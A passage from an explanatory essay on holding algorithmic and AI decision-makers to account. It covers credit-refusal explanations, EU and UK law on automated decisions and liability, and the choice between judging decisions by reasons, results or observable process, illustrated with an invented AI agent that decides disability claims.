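|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her real data | 2 | 1 | 1 | 39 | Refused |
| No earlier credit check | 2 | 1 | 0 | 42 | Refused |
| No unpaid bill | 2 | 0 | 1 | 51 | Accepted |
| Eight years at the address | 8 | 1 | 1 | 51 | Accepted |

The company could write to her: "You scored 39 and needed 50. If your record had shown no unpaid bill, you would have scored 51 and we would have accepted you." She can understand this without seeing the formula, and she learns what to check. If the bill belongs to the previous tenant of her flat, she can ask for a correction and a new decision.

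The company could just as truthfully have told her that she would have passed after eight years at her address, but that would have given her no reason to look at the bill. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that whoever selects the facts for an explanation gains power over the person who receives it. A company that wanted to avoid complaints could choose the change that is hardest to dispute.

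An accurate statement about a past decision can also be bad advice for the next application. Suppose she has the bill removed and applies again the following month. The company's first credit check now counts against her, which raises *C* to 2, so she scores 50 + 4 − 6 = 48. The company refuses her again, although its letter was correct. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people get a better result next time, but she would also have needed to know about the credit checks.

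The letter also doesn't show whether the score predicts anything. Imagine two companies that use the same formula. At the first, 20% of people who score 39 would stop paying, compared with 5% of those who score 51. At the second, 6% of both groups would stop paying, so the score doesn't help tell them apart. Both companies would send the applicant the same letter, and both letters would be faithful. Finding out where the score works would require payment records for many customers, including some with scores below 50. A company that refuses everyone below 50 never collects records for that group, which is the problem of selective labels again.

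The formula also gives up to 20 points for staying at one address, so it favours older people over students and recent immigrants. The applicant can't learn from her own letter how many students and recent immigrants the company refuses.

The benefits office could test its AI agent in a similar way, by adding a missing specialist's letter to a claimant's file and running the agent again. If the agent then approved the claim it had refused, the office would have evidence that the letter mattered, without relying on the agent's own account of its reasons. But a medical file can change in many ways, and a language model may give different answers for the same file. The office would need to run the agent repeatedly with and without the letter before it could tell the claimant with much confidence that the letter would have changed the result.

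### What American lenders must tell people they refuse

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The duty applies whether a computer or a loan officer made the decision. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and it must either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

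The official commentary on the regulation explains how to find the principal reasons behind a score. Under one method, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. In the invented example, say those people average +6 for time at their address, −1 for unpaid bills and −5 for credit checks. The applicant has +4, −12 and −3. She is 11 points behind them on bills and 2 behind on her address, but 2 ahead on credit checks, so the lender would name the unpaid bill first, and perhaps her short time at the address second.

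This leaves the lender less room to choose a convenient reason, because the commentary forbids leaving out any principal reason. A letter that mentioned only her address would break the rule. But the lender need not say how a factor counted against her or what would have changed the result. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. For a model with hundreds of inputs, four reasons may cover only a small part of the calculation.

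Regulation B also addresses whether a score predicts repayment, but separately from the notice. A lender that wants its scoring system to count age must base the system on data about past applicants, show that it is statistically sound and revalidate it periodically. Applicants it refuses receive the reasons for the decision but not the validation results.

### The right in the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give a clear and meaningful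 explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 covers decisions in which a person played a real part, so an official who carefully considered the agent's recommendation before refusing a disability claim would still have to explain what the agent contributed. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for fully automated decisions. Its text does not mention the "procedure and principles actually applied", and courts have not yet settled how much detail it requires. It also does not entitle the person to evidence that the system is accurate, although other parts of the Act impose duties on accuracy and logging.

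The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm NautaDutilh, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that this amendment has been in force since July 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main duties for high-risk systems, so someone refused a loan today might argue that it already applies. The lender could reply that the right makes little sense before the rules on high-risk systems take effect.

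### Proposed changes to the GDPR and new rules in Britain

The amendment to the AI Act was one half of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU technology law. The other half, which is not yet law, would change the GDPR. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, and to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a customer can argue that the phone company did not need to automate a refusal because an employee could have made the decision.

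*Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned that the change would make automated decisions about contracts easier to justify. It welcomed an early draft in which the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the rewrite. Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes how the Council brought back a version of the rewrite in May. That draft kept the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, and with it the prohibition that the Court had recognised in *SCHUFA*, but it kept the statement about contracts only in a recital. Barczentewicz, who favours more room for automation, considered that statement the Commission's most useful clarification and regretted its removal from the binding text.

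A less prominent proposal from the Commission could matter more for explanations. It would let controllers refuse people who use their access rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Since the Court has based the right to an explanation on the right of access in Article 15, making access requests easier to refuse also weakens the right to an explanation. A company might, for example, turn down a customer who wanted an explanation mainly to sue over a refused contract. In its May draft, the Council of the EU (2026) replaced the Commission's wording and required the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. EDRi wanted the law to add that checking whether a company has used data lawfully is never abusive in itself.

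The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick reports that this position would still make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate the final text. Until they finish, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the Court has interpreted them.

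In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in most cases if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as medical records, so a British office that automated its decisions on disability claims would still need the claimants' explicit consent or a legal basis backed by substantial public interest.

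British law still entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. But the Court of Justice's judgments since the end of 2020 don't bind British courts, though the courts may take them into account. If a phone company refuses a customer in London because of an automated score, the customer can cite the Austrian case, but a judge may not require the same explanation.

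## The case for judging AI decisions by their results

The example of the two credit companies shows that a score can have a faithful explanation and still predict nothing. Supporters of outcome accountability think that patients and claimants benefit most from a system that is usually right, and that the best way to find one is to check its decisions against what happened. Most of them value reasons too, but they would not give up much accuracy to get them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* speculates that AI could let courts check the substance of agencies' decisions directly again, rather than judging them mostly by their reasons.

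### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The best-known version of the argument comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London answered critics who wanted hospitals to avoid AI systems that nobody can explain, even if the alternatives were less accurate. London pointed out that doctors already rely on treatments nobody can fully explain, because patients who take them do better. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises patients' moods.

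Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking out more tissue would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting the supplements to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying more often than those who weren't. A reviewer who judged either treatment by the reasons for it would probably have approved it.

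London thought explanations were useful in some fields. Structural engineers, for example, understand the forces on a bridge so well that their calculations are good evidence that it will stand. Medical theories are much less reliable, so doctors need to test whether a treatment works. London called a blanket preference for simpler models in medicine a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate diagnosis can kill. He wanted hospitals to use an AI system only for tasks it had been tested on, preferably in trials against normal care, and to keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

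One of London's examples shows how hard it can be to choose the right test. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger. London argued that the models had correctly predicted deaths under normal treatment, and that the hospital's mistake would be to use them for a different decision.

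That is a defense of the model, but the researchers noticed the danger because one of their models was simple enough to read. A test against the old records would have counted the predictions for asthmatic patients as correct. A trial in which the model decided who went home might have exposed the problem, but only after patients were harmed.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, replied to London that a slightly less accurate system that clinicians understand could save more lives, because an accurate system helps patients only if clinicians use it well. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate explanation can make a clinician and an AI more accurate together. Both replies accept that patients' health is what matters, and disagree with London only about how to improve it. Their arguments matter less for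 an AI agent that decides disability claims alone, because no clinician is involved who could use the explanation.

London's argument also applies less easily to disability claims. A drug trial compares patients who received the treatment with patients who did not, but the benefits office never sees how the claimants it refused would have done at the two-year review.

### A right to a well-calibrated decision

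Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, made a similar argument about government, rejecting a general right to have a human decide one's case. His strongest counterexample came from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check had wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was refused help with housing until an official looked into it. But Huq also described Flint, Michigan, where the city had used a machine-learning tool to predict which homes had dangerous water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city gave up the tool and relied on human judgment about where to dig, and it found defective pipes far less often.

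Huq objects to human review mainly because reviewers make new mistakes while correcting old ones. He cited studies in which probation officers made predictions of reoffending less accurate overall by overriding statistical estimates. He proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In a 2021 essay for Psyche, he described this as a claim to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument rather than to a correct decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets his proposal as a call for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

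In statistics, a system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. Among all the claimants to whom it gives a 70% chance of qualifying, about 70% should qualify. In symbols,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*

where *S* is the probability that the system states and *Y* is 1 if the claimant qualifies and 0 if not.

Suppose the benefits office's agent states such a probability for every claimant and refuses everyone at 50% or below. To test the agent, the office has a panel of doctors examine 1,000 people chosen at random from all claimants, including those the agent refused, and treats the panel's verdict as correct.

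| Agent's stated chance | Agent's decision | Claimants | Qualified, according to the panel | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Refuse | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| 30% | Refuse | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 50% | Refuse | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| 70% | Approve | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| 90% | Approve | 400 | 300 | 75% |

The agent is well calibrated when it refuses people and overconfident when it approves them. The office could correct for this by treating a stated 90% as 75%, even if nobody knew why the agent was overconfident. But an agent that gave every claimant a 52% chance would be perfectly calibrated in this sample, because 520 of the 1,000 qualified, and it still couldn't tell claimants apart. The office therefore also has to check how well the agent separates people who qualify from people who don't.

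Huq used the term more broadly. For him, a well-calibrated system must not depend on flawed training data, must meet its industry's usual performance standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. Some of these requirements concern how developers built the system, so his proposal is closer to hybrid accountability than its name suggests. He limited it to decisions that governments make in large numbers and have enough past data on, and excluded those that involve ethical judgement. He considered welfare decisions suitable, but disability claims fit only partly, because whether someone in severe pain should have to work is partly an ethical question.

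### The charge of a double standard

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords concluded that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan objected to such demands in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Like Olsen and colleagues, they noted that nobody asks officials what happened in their brains, and they added that a judge may not know what actually determined a decision. People who reject an accurate machine because they cannot inspect its inner workings may end up with a less accurate human whom they cannot inspect either.

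Zerilli and colleagues still thought people should have a right to an explanation. They wanted machines to give the kind of explanation that humans give, such as which factors counted most. Their argument therefore limits how much explanation people can reasonably demand, but it does not make results the only test.

Günther and Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2021). Their example was the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had reported that the plane's nose was too high, and the flight-control software repeatedly pushed it down. A human-style explanation would be that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, but engineers trying to prevent another crash needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh argued that people can inspect and change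 a machine's design far more easily than a brain, and so have more responsibility for it. They also doubted that every machine decision has a human-style explanation, since an image-recognition system may combine thousands of pixels in a way that matches no human concept.

The Boeing example is a good argument for letting engineers and investigators see how a system works, though it doesn't show that each refused claimant needs the same access. It is also a problem for judging systems by results alone. Airlines kept flying the plane after the first crash, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia five months later, killing 157 people. Someone reviewing the design could have objected to the single sensor before either crash.

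Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the argument into two steps. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as humans, and the second is that, if so, people are wrong to demand more transparency from it. Hill rejects the second step because AI may be opaque in a different and more worrying way. People have long experience of how tired or prejudiced officials go wrong, but much less of a model that might change its answer because someone scanned the same letter at a different resolution.

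Another difficulty, which Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, is that automated systems tend to favour information that is easy to quantify, which can change what is being decided. For example, the benefits agent might in effect learn to judge whether a file resembles those that officials approved in the past. It might do this better than any official, but the office wants to know whether the claimant can work. Comparing humans and machines on accuracy is fair only if the measure of accuracy reflects the purpose of the decision.

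### Performance standards, strict liability and negligence

Some legal rules already judge mainly by results. A performance standard, for example, sets a target and leaves the method open. The car safety rule in the *State Farm* case was partly of this kind, because it let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts. A regulator can enforce such a standard without understanding every design, and a company that finds a cheaper way to meet the target can use it. But a company can also design its product to pass the test without meeting the target in normal use. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and controlled pollution fully only while a test was running. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

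Strict liability makes someone, such as the producer or the user, pay for harm without proof of carelessness. German law, for instance, generally makes the keeper of a car pay for injuries that its operation causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Negligence law makes a person or company pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, so a court has to examine what they did.

The difference matters most when a company knows more about possible precautions than a court does. A company might sell an AI agent that sets insulin doses for 10,000 patients, where each serious error causes €50,000 of harm. Without checks, the agent would make 20 serious errors a year. The industry's usual checks would halve that number. A new simulator would reduce it to four, but a court would not think to require one. The performance standard in this example allows at most ten serious errors a year.

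| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Harm to patients | Company pays under strict liability | Company pays under negligence | Company pays under performance standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | May not sell |
| Usual checks | €200,000 | €500,000 | €700,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Usual checks and simulator | €350,000 | €200,000 | €550,000 | €350,000 | €350,000 |

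Under strict liability the company buys the simulator, because it spends an extra €150,000 and saves €300,000 in compensation. Under negligence it stops at the usual checks, which are enough to persuade the court that it took care, and patients bear the remaining €500,000. The performance standard has the same effect here, since the company gains nothing by going below ten errors. But if an engineer discovered how to reach ten errors for €120,000 without the usual checks, the company could safely switch under the performance standard, while under negligence it might worry that a court would consider skipping the checks careless.

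A perfectly informed court would also require the simulator, which would shrink the advantage of strict liability. So the argument for strict liability is strongest when outsiders cannot tell which precautions are worthwhile, as is often the case with AI. Strict liability also adds the cost of the remaining errors to the price. With the simulator, that cost is €20 a patient, so patients who would gain less than €20 from the agent have a reason to keep their existing treatment.

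This assumes that injured patients can get compensation. Suppose that only one in five can show that the agent caused the harm. With no precautions, the company now pays €200,000 a year in compensation. With the usual checks it pays €300,000 in total, and with the simulator €390,000, so doing nothing is cheapest. A rule that works well when people can see and prove bad results gives the company the wrong incentive when most of those results stay hidden. Making the agent's developer pay for each overturned refusal would have much the same weakness in the benefits office, where nine in ten people who are refused never appeal.

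### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product, apart from free and open-source software supplied outside a business. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, so a bad result alone does not make the manufacturer liable.

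A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the design, the instructions, foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. A patient who received one wrong dose from the insulin agent could not prove a defect from that dose alone, because even a reasonably safe agent may sometimes make mistakes. Showing that a rival sold a better agent would not be enough either, since the directive rules out treating a product as defective for that reason alone. The manufacturer's incentive therefore lies somewhere between those in the strict liability and negligence columns of the table.

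Evidence about a group of products can help the patient. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case on heart devices under the old rules, the Court of Justice held that a court may treat a device as defective if it belongs to a group with a potential defect, without proof that the device itself was faulty. By analogy, a patient might rely on the insulin agent's record across thousands of other patients.

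The directive also makes a defect easier to prove in some cases. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer disobeys an order to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use, as when the agent orders ten times a patient's usual dose for no medical reason. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone, not just the manufacturer, to discover the defect while the product was under its control.

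The rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not money lost on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the position of JPMorgan's customers, who have to bear the losses that the bank's AI agent causes. A company that sold such an agent under its own brand in Europe would be liable without fault for injuries, but the directive would not make it repay lost money. A person the benefits office wrongly refused could not use the directive to recover the missing payments either, though she might have other remedies in national law.

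The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The Italian politician Brando Benifei discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European law in an October 2026 interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". But an explosion is easy to notice and to trace to the charger, while a person whom an AI agent refuses may never learn that anything went wrong.

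### What an average means to one claimant

The panel found that 22 of the 200 people in the first row of the calibration table qualified for the benefit. The agent had given each of them a 10% chance of qualifying and refused them. Its probabilities in that row were almost exactly right, but those 22 people still went without a benefit they qualified for.

Huq would reply that human officials also refuse people wrongly, and that a claimant should want whichever system does so least often. This argument is strong before anyone has applied, because every future claimant then has a reason to prefer the more accurate system. But after a refusal, a claimant may have information that the system lacked, such as the specialist's letter that was missing from her file. She then needs someone to read the letter, and evidence about the other 9,999 claims will not help her.

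Huq accepted that some claimants have such information, but feared that appeals would also attract people whom the agent had rightly refused. Whether this makes appeals harmful depends on how many of the people who appeal qualify and how often reviewers make mistakes. Suppose that a human reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong refusals that people appeal, but also overturns 20% of the correct ones. If both kinds of error count equally, appeals improve accuracy only if more than one in five of the people who appeal qualify.

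In the panel's sample, 104 of the 400 people the agent refused (26%) qualified. If the same share of the office's 400 appellants a year qualified, the reviewer would correct about 83 wrong refusals and wrongly approve about 59 people. If only 10% qualified, the reviewer would correct 32 and wrongly approve 72. Huq's evidence on probation officers does not show which is more likely here, because people overriding a prediction about reoffending often have little to add to it, while a claimant may bring new medical evidence. The office could find out by having the panel check a sample of appeals.

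Appeals can also help the office improve the agent. Huq argued in Psyche that reviewers should look beyond single cases to how the whole system performs. If thirty successful appeals all involved missing letters from the same hospital, the office could repair the connection to that hospital and reopen similar refusals, including ones nobody had appealed.

### Accurate decisions on forbidden grounds

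A decision can be statistically sound and still be unlawful. Insurers in the EU used to charge men and women different premiums, based on accurate data about accidents and life expectancy. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the exception in EU equality law that had allowed this. Sex still predicted risk, but insurers could no longer use it to set an individual's premium.

Supporters of outcome accountability can answer that an audit should compare results between groups as well as measure overall accuracy. This would reveal many problems, but the auditor first has to choose which results to compare. Suppose the benefits agent gives every claimant either an 80% or a 20% chance of qualifying, refuses those at 20%, and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 75 people receive the higher score. Of the 65 who qualify, the agent refuses five,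 or about 8%. In the second group, only 25 people receive the higher score, and the agent refuses 15 of the 35 who qualify, or about 43%. An auditor would find this gap by comparing wrong refusals, but not by comparing calibration. The gap could arise even if the agent had no information about which group a claimant belonged to.

The office could look for a forbidden ground more directly by rerunning the agent with only the claimant's stated nationality changed. If it did this with thousands of files and the decisions hardly ever changed, it would have good evidence that the agent was not relying on the stated nationality. The test could still miss an agent that inferred nationality from a claimant's name or the address of a clinic, so the office would have to vary those as well.

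Such a test also requires the office to know which grounds to look for, and people, rather than the system, may have chosen the ground. When officials used ChatGPT to select humanities grants to cancel, an accuracy audit could have measured how well it identified grants related to DEI. A more accurate tool would have spared the colonial house in Albany, but McMahon's constitutional objections would have applied equally if every label had been correct.

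## The case for choosing the test by what can be observed

Doctors could see that aspirin worked but could not explain why. A judge reviewing a car safety rule can read the agency's reasons, but nobody will know for years how many lives the rule saves. Several economists and organisation theorists have concluded from such differences that neither reasons nor results are the best test in every case, and that the people who hold a decision-maker to account should first ask what they can observe.

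### Ouchi's rule and a test of it in 54 shops

Ouchi (1979), in *Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, sorted tasks by whether the organisation knows which methods work and whether it can measure the results. In a tin-can factory, managers understand the process completely, so a supervisor who sees every worker and machine follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. In a fashionable boutique, nobody can write rules for picking dresses that will sell, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns. The factory should therefore supervise how the work is done, while the boutique should judge its buyers by their results.

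The managers of the Apollo moon programme could have controlled either the steps or the result, since engineers could specify every step and anyone could see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi thought controlling the steps was the obvious choice, with hundreds of people on the ground monitoring them, because a single failure would have been unacceptable. A company's research laboratory can't use either method, because nobody knows which rules produce a breakthrough and its value may take decades to appear. Ouchi's answer was to choose scientists carefully and rely on the norms they learned in training, which seminars, conferences and journal articles reinforce.

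Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, added two points from economics. An organisation can buy information, for example by hiring more supervisors, so what it can observe depends partly on what it is willing to spend. Paying people by results also makes them carry some of the risk, because they can do everything right and still get poor results.

She tested the combined theory on 54 speciality shops in a shopping centre in the San Francisco Bay Area. Thirty-three paid their salespeople a salary or an hourly rate, which she counted as control of behaviour, and 21 paid them at least partly by commission. Her model predicted the type of pay correctly for 83% of the shops, while guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 61%. The selling task had the strongest effect on the type of pay, and risk had the weakest. Shops where customers needed a lot of help tended to pay commission, because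 a manager cannot easily prescribe what a good salesperson should do in a long conversation. Shops with closer supervision tended to pay salaries.

The study shows that shops choose pay roughly as the theory predicts. It does not show that shops that follow the theory do better, although Eisenhardt expected competition to push them towards efficient arrangements. The 83% is also somewhat inflated, because she fitted the model to the same shops. She also observed that salespeople on commission usually don't choose the goods, prices or advertising, yet viable shops still judge them by their sales. This counts against the common objection that people shouldn't be judged by results they only partly control.

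### Wilson's four kinds of agency

The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied a similar idea to government in his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*. He asked whether an agency's managers can see the work their staff do, and whether they can see its effects. The last column of the table applies his four kinds of agency to tasks in a benefits office.

| Kind of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the result? | Wilson's example | Similar task in a benefits office |
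|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection | Paying the right amount on time |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Refusing a claim from a written file |
| Craft | No | Yes | Inspectors who enforce wage laws | Helping a claimant find a job |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrols | Judging a claimant's pain on a home visit |

The invented AI agent's refusals are therefore procedural work, since the office can read the file and the log but rarely learns whether a refusal was right. Its approvals are closer to production work because the two-year review eventually tests them. An office that followed Wilson's scheme would judge refusals mainly by method and give more weight to results when judging approvals.

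Wilson asks whether the work can be observed, while Ouchi asks whether people understand how it produces results. A benefits office that logs every step its agent takes can see the work, but if nobody there understands disability assessment, the log won't help it much in judging whether those steps are a good way to assess pain. *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations* argues that in information systems development, knowledge of the task is a key factor in which type of control people use.

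Wilson's scheme was influential, but researchers had hardly measured it until Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson’s Bureaucracy*, coded more than 20,000 objectives that American federal agencies set for themselves between 2000 and 2012. They counted an objective as observable if the agency's own work could achieve it, and as unobservable if success depended on other people or outside conditions. As Wilson had predicted, production and craft agencies performed worse when political appointees played a larger part in running them. This supports his classification, but because the finding concerns who should lead an agency, it doesn't show that each kind of agency needs a different form of accountability.

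*Getting better but feeling worse* (Gregory, 2000) describes what can happen when a government treats most public work as production. New Zealand's reforms separated outputs, the services an agency delivers, from outcomes, the effects of those services. Outputs are usually easier to measure, so managers had a reason to concentrate on them. Gregory doubted that this suited social work or probation, where managers can count every interview and still learn little about whether anyone's life improved. He gave few concrete examples and admitted that most judgements of the reforms, for or against, were ideological. But a benefits office could easily make the same mistake by rewarding the supplier of its AI agent for the number of claims decided per day.

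### Why method should count when results are noisy

The economist Bengt Holmström gave a more exact answer in 1979. His informativeness principle holds that a worker's pay should depend on any signal that reveals something about the worker's effort that the result does not already reveal. An employer can ignore a signal *s* only if, for every result *x*,

P(*s* | *x*, care) = P(*s* | *x*, no care)

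In words, once the employer knows the result, the signal must be equally likely whether or not the worker took care.

Suppose the benefits office hires outside doctors to examine claimants. A thorough examination takes extra time, which the doctor values at €100, and the office cannot observe the examination. It can later have a panel re-examine the claimant, and it can check whether the doctor's notes cover every complaint in the file. The panel agrees with 90% of thorough examinations and 80% of hasty ones. The notes cover every complaint in 90% of thorough examinations and 40% of hasty ones. For a given level of care, the results of the two checks are independent. The office pays a bonus on top of a basic fee and cannot fine the doctors.

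| Office pays the bonus if | Chance after thorough examination | Chance after hasty examination | Smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile | Average bonus cost per thorough examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel agrees | 90% | 80% | €1,000 | €900 |
| The notes are complete | 90% | 40% | €200 | €180 |
| Both | 81% | 32% | €204 | €165 |

When the bonus depends on the panel alone, care raises the doctor's chance of getting it by only ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least €1,000 to cover the €100 cost of care. Checking the notes makes care far cheaper to encourage, but the noisy result is still worth using because the cheapest bonus depends on both checks.

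In Holmström's own model, the savings arise for a different reason, which is that workers who dislike risk want extra pay when their pay depends on noisy results. Either way, the principle leaves out the cost of collecting the signal, so the office would still have to compare the savings with the cost of reading the notes.

The signal also has to be hard to fake. If hasty doctors used a language model to complete their notes, the notes would be complete 90% of the time whether or not the doctor had taken care. A bonus for passing both checks would then cost the office €900, the same as if it had never looked at the notes.

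### When watching makes people conform

The economist Andrea Prat showed in 2005 that seeing more of what a decision-maker does can make decisions worse. In his model, experts want to look competent, so when their employer can see their actions, they may lean towards whatever a competent expert would most probably have done.

Suppose that 70% of claimants do not qualify. Half the doctors are able and always reach the right answer, while the others are right 60% of the time, and no doctor knows which kind she is. If a doctor's examination points to approval, approval is right about 63% of the time, so she should recommend it. But if the office sees only her recommendation and expects doctors to report what they find, an approval will lower its estimate of the chance that she is able from 50% to 39%, while a refusal would raise it to 56%. A doctor who cares about her reputation will therefore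 recommend refusal even when her findings point to approval. Once every doctor does this, the office loses the information from the examinations and can no longer tell the able doctors from the others.

This pressure disappears if the office sees only whether the doctor was right, because she then gains by giving her best answer. Prat also found that observing actions is more useful when the employer can observe results too. The benefits office's review would not help much because it covers only approvals, so a doctor who recommends refusal need not worry that it will prove her wrong.

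Prat's result is compatible with Holmström's. Complete notes are evidence of how carefully the doctor worked, whereas in Prat's case the office sees which answer she gave and thinks better of her for giving the expected one. A process test is safer if it checks whether the decision-maker looked at the evidence and doesn't favor a particular conclusion.

### Company directors and the business judgment rule

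Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, deliberately avoid judging directors' decisions by their results. Under the business judgment rule, the courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision would benefit the company. A shareholder who sues over a loss has to overcome that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors were grossly careless in informing themselves or had a personal interest in the deal. Otherwise the court leaves the decision alone, however much money the company lost.

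In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for a decision that seemed to have turned out well. The board of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, had agreed to sell it for $55 a share when the shares were trading at about $38. The directors decided in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. They had no study of the company's value and had not read the merger agreement. The court found them grossly negligent and rejected the high price as a defence, because a price above the market's does not show what a company is worth. It sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the shares had been worth more than $55, and the parties settled for about $23.5 million.

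So the result mattered only for deciding how much the directors owed. In 1986 Delaware let companies exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and many did. That removed most of the legal consequences from this form of process accountability.

American judges have given several reasons for the rule. In *Joy v. North* (1982), Judge Ralph Winter wrote that a decision that was reasonable at the time may look like a "wild hunch" years later. He added that shareholders can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies, and would be worse off if fear of lawsuits made directors too cautious. In 2009, after Citigroup had lost billions of dollars on risky mortgages, the Delaware judge William Chandler dismissed most of a lawsuit against its directors, partly because hindsight makes it easy to believe they should have foreseen the losses.

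The argument about hindsight applies equally to a refused disability claim, but the argument about spreading risk does not. A claimant has only one claim, and correct decisions on other people's claims don't compensate her for a wrong decision on hers. Shareholders can also hold directors responsible for results without going to court, by selling their shares or voting the board out. If directors profit personally from a deal, a Delaware court will usually examine the price as well as the procedure. In company law, courts therefore rely on process mainly where they trust the directors' motives and where someone else is watching the results.

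### Intelligence analysts and the swing of blame

American intelligence agencies also rate analysts mainly on method. Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards from 2007, requires analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. The directive also lists accuracy, but Tetlock and Mellers point out its caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish and that evaluators can judge it only afterwards. A 2015 revision made results easier to check by tying words to probabilities, so that "likely" means between 55% and 80%. If an analyst calls fifty events likely, between about 28 and 40 of them should happen.

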